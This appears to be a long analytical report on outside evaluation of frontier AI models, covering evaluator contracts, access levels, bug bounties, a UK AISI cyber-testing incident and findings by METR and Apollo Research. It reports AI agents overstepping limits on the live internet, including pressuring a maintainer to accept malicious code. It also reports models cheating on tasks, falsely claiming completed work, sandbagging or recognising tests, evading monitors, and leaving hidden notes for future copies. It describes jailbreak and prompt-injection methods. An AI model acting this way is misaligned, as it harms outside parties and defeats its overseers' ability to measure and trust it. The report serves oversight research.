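| Count | All recommendations | Adopted | High urgency | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for all reviewers | 22 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| METR, for its own advice | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5, and one in part |

These numbers are slightly inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other two reviewers made five, but they would have needed to make six to bring the high-urgency total to 12. OpenAI probably grouped or labelled some of the items differently. METR also reports that OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, one more than METR did.

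The extra one may well be METR's request for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI lists this as done because it clarified the criteria and explained why it was keeping ProtocolQA. METR counts it as only partly addressed. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

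OpenAI explained why it rejected three other high-urgency recommendations. The first was to let the model make several attempts and choose the best on every test. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected it to add little on the others. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the paper that the reviewers saw in draft, supports this for hacking, where neither that technique nor two others raised scores by more than four percentage points. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test measured the same skill. The third was to compare refusals between open and closed models, which OpenAI thought would be uninformative.

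OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in either field, even after retraining. The review gave this conclusion better support because the final tests were harder to dismiss than the first ones. But readers still can't compare the scores with the rule OpenAI applied to them.

### What assessors sign

OpenAI published extracts from its agreements with assessors who test models before release. Assessors keep the right to use their work for non-commercial research, education and academic publication, but they need permission to reveal confidential information and OpenAI's written approval before each publication.

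The definition of confidential information covers the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, and any work the assessor produced using that model. The definition includes individual versions of a model, so a flaw found only in an early version could stay confidential after the finished model is released. In one extract, the terms of the agreement are also confidential.

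Another extract is less restrictive. Its confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets, and it exempts non-commercial research based on the public version of a model. The extracts use different names for the parties, which suggests they come from different contracts, so an assessor may not be subject to all of these terms.

OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors in cash, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline. The company says no payment depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, though an assessor may still hope for another contract.

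OpenAI gave further details in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. An evaluator who runs separate tests on the released model can publish without OpenAI's approval. OpenAI and the evaluator agree on which extracts to include in system cards, but OpenAI has the final say. The longest continuous access it gave any outside evaluator before the release of o3 was two to three weeks.

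METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In the passage about criteria for "High" capability, METR's gpt-oss review had compared the published research paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers drafts confidential. According to Lucas Sato of METR, the cuts to its GPT-5 report included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. METR says the cuts did not alter its conclusions in either report.

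### Practice at other developers

Anthropic describes similar work but does not quote its contracts. Its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, names METR, UK AISI and US CAISI among the organisations that have tested its models. External evaluators use an API and, if eligible, a setting that stops Anthropic from storing their prompts and the model's responses. OpenAI offers a similar setting when technically feasible. Such settings protect assessors as well as secrets, because a developer that stored an assessor's private test questions could train on them, even by accident.

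Anthropic also commissions subject experts to look for weaknesses in how it enforces its usage policy. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, told the company about signals often seen when adults groom children. Anthropic used the advice to update its filters, its policy and its models' training, and to design tests for later models. It has worked on extremism with three specialist groups, including a research centre at Middlebury.

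Outsiders also review the risk reports Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain why it considers further development and release acceptable. These reviews resemble the gpt-oss review, but a risk report covers more, including the threats the company expects and the protections it has in place.

Google DeepMind and Meta do not appear to have published contract terms comparable to OpenAI's. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, xAI said it had commissioned no independent testing of the model in question before release. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported outside testing but declined to name the testers. It gave them more than three weeks of access, longer than OpenAI did, and said it had committed in advance to reproducing an independent report without cuts. Outsiders can't easily check that commitment without knowing who wrote the report.

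### What an evaluation report should state

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) argues that a report should state exactly what claim a test supports and give evidence that the result is valid. The table lists the three kinds of claim OpenAI distinguishes and the set-up each needs.

| Claim | Suitable set-up | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do a task | The best software and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | Treating a score from a weak set-up as the model's limit |
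| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with the same software or a fixed selection of it | Crediting a model with an improvement that came from the set-up |
| The safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | Claiming resistance to experts after trying only simple prompts |

The software around a model, called a harness, supplies its prompts, tools and memory, and handles errors. A model breaking into a simulated company network might run hundreds of commands over several hours. With a simple harness, a password it found in the first hour may no longer be in the text it can read by the third. A better harness summarises the earlier work and keeps the password. GPT-5.5 performed better on OpenAI's simulated networks with a harness that did this.

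Harnesses can also make attacks on safeguards more effective. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, it used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a harness that inserted the same jailbreak pattern into each harmful request and kept it in place after the safeguards blocked an attempt. A person typing prompts by hand might have given up and reported that the safeguards worked.

A model with a larger computing budget can reason for longer and try more approaches. In another UK AISI test, performance improved by up to 59% when the limit was raised from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Scores were still rising at the upper limit, so a report should describe a result like this as a lower bound on what the model can do.

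The number of attempts is also part of the budget. Gray Swan's 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra allowed up to 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent and every scenario equally hard, the chance of success on a single attempt would be

1 − (1 − 0.085)^(1/15) ≈ 0.6%.

Both numbers describe the same model, but 0.6% sounds much safer. (If some scenarios were easier than others, the average for one attempt would be somewhat higher.)

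OpenAI therefore suggests that reports consider the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of succeeding. An attack that costs $20 to try and works 2% of the time costs $1,000 per success on average. That is cheap for a gang planning to rob a bank, if the failed attempts don't expose the gang. For gpt-oss, OpenAI estimated that reaching a 75% success rate on professional-level hacking challenges would take 367 attempts at each. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but could deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

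The company also warns that an excessive budget can make a risk look more likely or severe than it is. This warning is reasonable, but a developer benefits when evaluators assume that attackers have little money or patience. Reporting results at several budgets would let readers make their own assumption about attackers.

OpenAI wants reports to explain how the evaluators checked for several other distortions:

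- Reward hacking, where a model gets credit through a shortcut. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was that it could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Excluding the successes that relied on shortcuts reduced this to about six.
- Refusals, which can make a capable model look incapable.
- Contamination, where the model has already seen the answers. In one of OpenAI's own hacking tests, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the software flaw it had been given, then remembered a different published flaw and used that.
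- Broken problems, such as a task with a missing file or a wrong answer in the scoring key.
- Sandbagging. A model may perform well and still show in its reasoning that it suspects a test, as Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found with GPT-5.5.

A report must also identify the exact system the evaluators tested. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI then changed them. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming campaigns confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks. But UK AISI could not verify this final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. UK AISI's result therefore applies with certainty only to the earlier safeguards.

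Developers' reports have often left out details of this kind. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three reports from spring 2025 against a list of reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its use of ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biological questions. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. All three came out a year before OpenAI's advice, so newer reports may meet more of the criteria.

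The playbook recommends that evaluators disclose their tasks, software, budget and checks, but not that developers publish the score at which they would consider a model dangerous. In the gpt-oss review, METR had asked OpenAI to publish such a score. Without one, an assessor can follow every recommendation and still not know whether its result should have delayed a release.

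## What outside researchers are allowed to see and do

More money lets an outside researcher run more tests, but not tests that the developer won't allow. Suppose she wants to know whether a model can break into a company's network, and the public version refuses to try. Let q be the chance that her access gets her past the refusals at all, and r the chance that a single run then reveals the dangerous ability. Her chance of finding it in n runs is

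q × [1 − (1 − r)^n],

the same formula as for testers who share their tools. Money raises n, while better access raises q.

In an invented example, r = 0.05, and q = 0.1 on the public service because she first has to find a jailbreak. At $96.32 a run, the cost of the best AI set-up in the hacking contest mentioned earlier, $1,000 buys ten runs and a 4% chance of finding the ability. A $25,000 gift buys 246 runs after the University of Washington's fee, but her chance never rises above 10%. If the developer switches the refusals off for her, so that q = 1, ten runs give her a 40% chance. Whenever the refusals are hard enough to get past, $1,000 with access gives her a better chance than $25,000 without it.

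### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with a model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines these into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, partly to clarify what the EU's code of practice means by "appropriate" access.

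| Access | What evaluators can do | Flaws they can find | Flaws likely to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service only | Use the released product | Jailbreaks and bad behaviour that ordinary users could meet | Every flaw until after release, and abilities behind the safeguards |
| AL1 (black-box) | Query unreleased and helpful-only versions, read the model's reasoning, switch filters off | Dangerous abilities, common jailbreaks, risky tendencies | Rare failures, backdoors, abilities that prompting doesn't bring out |
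| AL2 (grey-box) | Also retrain the model, read log-probabilities, see how filters respond | Rare answers, abilities that retraining brings out, gaps in filters | Backdoors and deliberate underperformance that leave no trace in the output |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also inspect and change the model's internal signals | Some backdoors, hidden abilities and deliberate underperformance | Weaknesses in the company's own security and decisions |

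Evaluators with black-box access can send the model prompts and read its answers, but can't inspect its internals. At AL1 they can still learn a lot, because they can test the model with and without its safeguards, and reading its reasoning helps them tell whether it can't do a task or won't.

Outside researchers are likely to miss rare failures, because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible prompts. One such failure is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that starts only when the model reads a certain trigger. If the trigger were five words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10^20 possibilities, and a million random guesses would almost certainly miss it.

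At AL2, evaluators can also read log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word or part of a word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous one. With log-probabilities, she can read its likelihood after a single query. Longer answers are harder to assess this way because the same dangerous advice can be worded in many ways. She can also retrain the model on her own data, which can bring out abilities that prompts don't.

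At AL3, evaluators can see the signals that pass through the model as it works, and calculate how changing them would change its answers. They can use these calculations to guide a search for backdoors instead of relying on luck. They can also look for internal signs that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. The evidence for these methods comes from open-weight models. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model as of January 2026.

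Evaluators' findings also depend on what the developer tells them. A model's system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, and evaluators who haven't seen it may mistake an instruction to refuse for a lack of ability. At AL1 the developer shares the system prompt, lists the dangerous topics covered in the training data, and briefly describes its own test results. At AL2 it also explains how it ran those tests, and at AL3 it shares the full reports and transcripts.

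The levels are not entirely consistent. Charnock and colleagues summarise AL1 as "minimal information", yet it includes the design and performance of the filters, which they elsewhere class as substantial information. They also give AL1 evaluators at least 20 business days, then describe this as minimal time that doesn't allow for new tests. More usefully, they argue that one kind of access can't make up for another. An evaluator with the complete training data but only black-box access may have little chance of finding a backdoor, and an evaluator with full access but only three days can't use most of it.

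Even AL3 covers only the model and its safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that risk also comes from a company's hardware and governance. A perfect inspection of the model wouldn't show whether thieves could copy it, or whether managers ignore warnings from staff. The paper proposes a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two aren't yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

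### Where current programmes fall

Free credits leave researchers below AL1, because the credits pay for models that anyone can already use. As of May 2026, the programme described in Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* gave successful applicants $1,000 in credits for work on AI safety and alignment, with more only in rare cases. The credits cover standard models but not unreleased ones. Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month, sometimes receives thousands in a week, and doesn't explain rejections. It reminds applicants that they can buy access in the meantime, so the programme adds little for a lab that already has money.

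OpenAI runs a similar programme. Its terms in August 2026 offered up to $1,000 in credits for any public model. The credits expire after 12 months, with no extensions. OpenAI reviews applications only in March, June, September and December, so a student who just misses a review may wait more than three months for an answer. Applicants need a current affiliation with a university, research organisation or non-profit that does research. Those who change institutions can't take their credits with them, but they can apply again. OpenAI particularly wants to help researchers with little money.

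Early-access schemes go further by letting researchers use models before release. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply for this access to its next models. They could build new evaluations, or controlled demonstrations of serious harm that widely used models couldn't yet cause. This gave them part of AL1, but the invitation did not promise helpful-only versions or information about the safeguards. Applications closed on 10 January 2025. Anthropic reserves its unreleased models for a very small number of testing partners.

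Government institutes and contracted assessors get more access, though how much varies. Anthropic and OpenAI have given UK AISI and US CAISI several versions of their filters, details of the filters' design, and the scores the filters assigned to prompts, which is AL2 access. But UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most a quarter of the time required for AL1. Developers may also offer an assurance instead of data, as OpenAI did when it told METR that its findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own results.

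Researchers who download an open-weight model get AL3's access to the model itself without asking anyone, but they don't get its training data or the developer's test records. A lab with one of Microsoft's $25,000 gifts could do ambitious white-box research this way, but it would learn about the open model and only indirectly about Copilot.

### Account bans and safe harbours

Automated monitors cannot easily distinguish researchers who test safeguards from criminals. If a researcher sends a model 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks to see how many it refuses, nearly all her prompts may break the usage rules. Anthropic takes action when an organisation's prompts reach certain violation rates, and receiving its research credits does not exempt an organisation. It also recommends that research programmes with many members share a single account, so one student's jailbreak tests could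 cause the whole group to lose access.

OpenAI also holds researchers to its ordinary usage policies. Its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* tells researchers who believe they were mistakenly banned for safety research to appeal through the help centre. An appeal can restore an account, but if that takes three weeks, the researcher may miss a deadline or find that the model has changed halfway through an experiment.

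Bans probably distort research as well as delay it. Tests on the most dangerous topics produce the most serious violations, so a cautious researcher has a reason to study less dangerous ones. The terms of service can therefore discourage outside testing where it would be most useful, even if the company never bans anyone unfairly.

In March 2024, a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT asked AI companies to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow set rules, or suspend their accounts. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, companies could let trusted bodies such as universities vet applicants. They could also allow an independent review of suspensions.

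Anthropic and OpenAI now offer parts of this account protection. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to request an exemption, and if Anthropic approves, it labels the account accordingly. This is sensible for joint projects but doesn't much help a critic who knows nobody at the company. OpenAI's appeals go to OpenAI itself. Neither arrangement guarantees that an independent researcher can study jailbreaks without losing her account.

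In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still calling on developers and policymakers to create safe harbours. They would limit protection to those who follow established best practice, and they warn against leaving nobody liable for harm. Some limits of this kind are necessary because a test can damage systems whose owners never agreed to take part.

### What AI bug bounties cover

A bug bounty gives researchers permission to look for certain flaws and a chance to be paid. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for AI risks that don't count as ordinary security flaws. A prompt injection report qualifies if an attacker's text can hijack somebody's AI agent and make it do something harmful or leak private information, and the attack works at least 50% of the time.

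This threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. If a hidden instruction on a popular web page hijacks 10% of the agents that read it, and 10,000 agents visit, the attacker gains control of 1,000. A report of this attack would not meet the bounty's threshold for prompt injection.

The bounty also covers agents that carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of its confidential information, and ways around its account controls, such as evading a ban. Other harmful actions by agents can qualify if the harm is plausible and material. When a test involves another company's service, the researcher must also follow that company's terms.

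Jailbreaks don't qualify, but OpenAI deals with some of them in private campaigns that researchers must apply to join, including campaigns on biological risk in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. A tool that leaks passwords fits these criteria better than a chatbot that encourages delusions, because correcting the chatbot might take months of retraining.

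OpenAI didn't state in its announcement what it pays. Researchers also apply to join Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty Program, which covers jailbreaks, and Anthropic directs people there when they ask for an exemption from its usage rules. Its unclaimed $15,000 prize for a universal jailbreak of its classifiers gives some idea of the rewards. Entrants spent roughly 3,000 hours in total, so the prize would have come to about $5 an hour. Few specialists would enter for the money at that rate unless they expected to be much better than the other entrants.

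### The tests that reached real systems

Deeper access creates risks for developers and takes staff time to supervise. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could leak trade secrets, work out parts of a model's design from its log-probabilities, or misuse a helpful-only version. They recommend keeping the model on the developer's servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and recording what they do, and they consider AL2 clearly within developers' reach. These precautions mainly guard against what people might do, but in July 2026 two outside testers had trouble with the models themselves.

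UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which AI agents had to attack a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The institute had turned off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

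Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. OpenAI (2026) explains that these two actions involved real outside accounts and services that the model didn't need for the task.

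UK AISI found no real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. It acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The ten runs are also a poor guide to how often such behaviour would recur, because they weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

The agents had not broken out of a sealed environment, and UK AISI's own decisions contributed to the incident. The institute hadn't told the agents what they could and couldn't do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. Agents also misbehaved in runs with the right instructions, so the faulty prompt explains only part of what happened. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account,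 didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

The institute also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff then stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

The models were partly at fault. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulated conditions for UK AISI. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. Testers therefore couldn't have relied on a clearer prompt, though it might have reduced the problem.

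The security firm Irregular told OpenAI's models that they were offline during tests, but a set-up mistake connected them to the internet, and the name of a fictional target matched a real domain. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular normally checks for such matches. Most of its thousands of tests went as planned, but in a few, models attacked real systems, took login details and got into a live database.

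Unlike the incident at UK AISI, Irregular's tests led to successful break-ins. Models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during the tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In early August, Irregular was still auditing the OpenAI case and had found no effects beyond the affected website's own data.

### How outside testing changed

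UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its evaluations (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. UK AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

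The pause lasted about two months. On 22 September, before the pause ended, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Safer test environments are worth some delay, but while a government institute pauses its riskiest tests, it doesn't learn what new models can do in those areas.

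Other organisations promised changes too. UK AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets the conditions for stopping a test. It also planned to bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to improve shared practices. Irregular planned to document its set-ups better, monitor its logs more closely and share information about incidents faster.

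Irregular still defends controlled internet access for some tests, because real attackers use the internet. The argument is reasonable: if testers blocked everything except downloads of approved tools, a model that would have found a better tool elsewhere would look less capable than it is. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI security non-profit Palisade Research, takes a similar view in The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. He considers firms like Irregular necessary, but wants better safeguards for testers and government regulators.

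In September, UK AISI's access to new models came under threat for a different reason. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited by Kelly. In explaining the request, a senior US official said that the developers were American companies and that this was the policy for every new frontier model, but did not mention the July incident.

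*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that UK AISI regained its access after 17 days. But the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. Its tests before release depend on the developers' goodwill and, as the September request showed, on the White House.

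## What outside evaluators have found

The best-documented findings come from US CAISI, UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, all of which had more access than the public. Each finding matters more if the developer didn't already know about the flaw, because an in-house team would probably have dealt with a known flaw anyway.

### Two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, operates a computer for its user and can visit websites where the user has logged in. US CAISI had early access, which helped its staff understand how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate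 the user on other websites.

CAISI's staff first thought that ChatGPT Agent's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker, but then built an attack that succeeded about half the time. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the initial doubt to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI. The attack required knowledge of both ordinary software security and AI agents, which CAISI's team had. The team also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

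OpenAI fixed the two flaws within one business day of hearing about them. It had almost certainly missed them, because a company that can repair a flaw so quickly has little reason to leave it in a product on sale. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone had exploited them. The attack's 50% success rate is high for its kind, since an attacker with two independent attempts would succeed 75% of the time. But it only just meets the minimum that OpenAI later set for prompt injections in its safety bounty, so a freelance researcher with a slightly less reliable version might have earned nothing.

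### Months of attacks on safeguards

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal policy on biological misuse. UK AISI's testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off some protections so they could test others separately. The two teams met about once a week. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and UK AISI attacked them again.

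UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to train its filters further. Several of the flaws came from how OpenAI had configured parts of the product, not from the quality of the filters. These flaws let harmful material in or out without triggering the moderation system. UK AISI found them by testing the whole product, and testers who examined only the filters would have missed them.

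Towards the end, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but they took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of warnings during development. According to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before. The warnings matter because an ordinary attacker, unlike UK AISI, can lose her account. If each warning led to a ban with a probability of only 5%, an attacker who set off 100 of them would have a 0.6% chance of keeping her account to the end. (The numbers are invented, and she could open new accounts.)

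It is harder to tell what OpenAI had missed here than with ChatGPT Agent. Some of the flaws were in prototypes, and its own staff might have found them before release. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, but doesn't say how many of UK AISI's findings also came up in that testing. It fairly points out that real attackers, without UK AISI's access, would have found some of the failures much harder to discover.

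Both institutes also tested Anthropic's constitutional classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They could start with an unprotected model and work up to one with every safeguard. Anthropic also told them which vulnerabilities it had already documented, so they could focus on finding ones new to the company.

The institutes found several universal jailbreaks, some before deployment and some after. One exposed a whole class of weaknesses, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw. The institutes also built software that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became an effective universal one. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's first public contest. The institutes' access probably explains much of the difference, but they tested a different version from the contestants, and Anthropic hasn't published how many hours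 the institutes spent.

Progress on one safeguard doesn't necessarily carry over to another. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, UK AISI needed only six hours of expert work in the spring of 2026 to develop the universal jailbreak mentioned earlier for the model's cyber safeguards. The institute couldn't check the final safeguards because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

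### METR's time horizons

METR measures how long a task a model can complete, with length defined by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, which number over a hundred and mainly concern software. METR uses the average of their successful times (a geometric mean) as the length of the task. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. The curve has the form

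p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon.

A model's horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A six-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every six-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third and always failed another third.

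METR's correction for shortcuts cut GPT-5.4's horizon from about 13 hours to about six. If β were 1, the correction would lower the model's predicted chance of completing a 24-hour task from 35% to 20%. To find the shortcuts, METR has software and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then check each one. The whole evaluation covers about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one or two weeks.

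METR was correcting its own first estimate, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI missed anything. But anyone who ran the same tasks and trusted the automatic scores would have reported a horizon more than twice as long.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of cheating determined almost the entire result. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

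| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, and its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it too had found cheating, in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

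METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. This was the most important safety question, and METR based its answer on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

METR found the cheating slightly reassuring because it was fairly open. OpenAI's monitoring had also caught the model misbehaving inside the company, and OpenAI had shared those incidents. METR therefore thought more dangerous tendencies would probably come to light too. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

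### Models that suspect a test

In one of Apollo Research's tests for sandbagging, GPT-5.5 had a reason to do badly because it had information that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. It answered 99.6% of the questions correctly anyway. It was the first OpenAI model that didn't underperform in any of Apollo's sandbagging tests.

Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, which made the result less reassuring. In 52% of the samples that gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% of the samples that gave no such reason. The model may have answered honestly because it recognised the test.

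Visible suspicion can't explain the whole result, however. The other 48% of the samples showed no clear signs of it. Even if all the wrong answers were among them, the error rate there would be

0.4 / 48 ≈ 0.8%,

so GPT-5.5 was more than 99% accurate in those samples as well. What remains is the possibility that the model suspected a test without writing it down. That possibility is becoming harder to exclude. Visible suspicion was less common in GPT-5.6 Sol, but Apollo warned that this could mean either less awareness or awareness that evaluators can't see, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being caught.

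Apollo also found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Apollo nevertheless found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. OpenAI included all these results in the system card, so readers can see the overall judgement and the reasons for caution about it.

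Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Scheming research*, its page of findings for each model. Ivanov, quoting the system card in a forum post, notes that Apollo received an early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and that one reason it declined was the model's strong awareness of being tested. The card came out on 5 February. With more time, Apollo might have managed an assessment, but only if it could design tests that the model didn't recognise.

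### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, either to the public or within the company. Apollo had tested this version and found that it schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), the model tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Anthropic published Apollo's advice in the model's system card, and Fortune (2025) also reported it.

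According to the card, Anthropic's staff had already seen largely the same behaviour in this version. They attributed most of it to the model's readiness to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, a fault they had not yet corrected when Apollo tested it. Apollo didn't think the version was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

Apollo Research advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of a model, and Anthropic released a later version instead. Apollo lists results only for the early version, so its findings can't confirm that the later one was fit for release, and readers have to rely on Anthropic's own tests for that. A second round of testing by Apollo would have been a better response to such strong advice.

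### Agreement and disagreement over GPT-6 Astra

Outside evaluators often confirm what the developer already believes. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given a model before. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI reported that in its in-house tests Astra had, among other things, escaped from a web browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

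UK AISI tested the rating with Zero Energy, a simulated company network. It is the institute's hardest cyber range (a network for practicing attacks), and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI.

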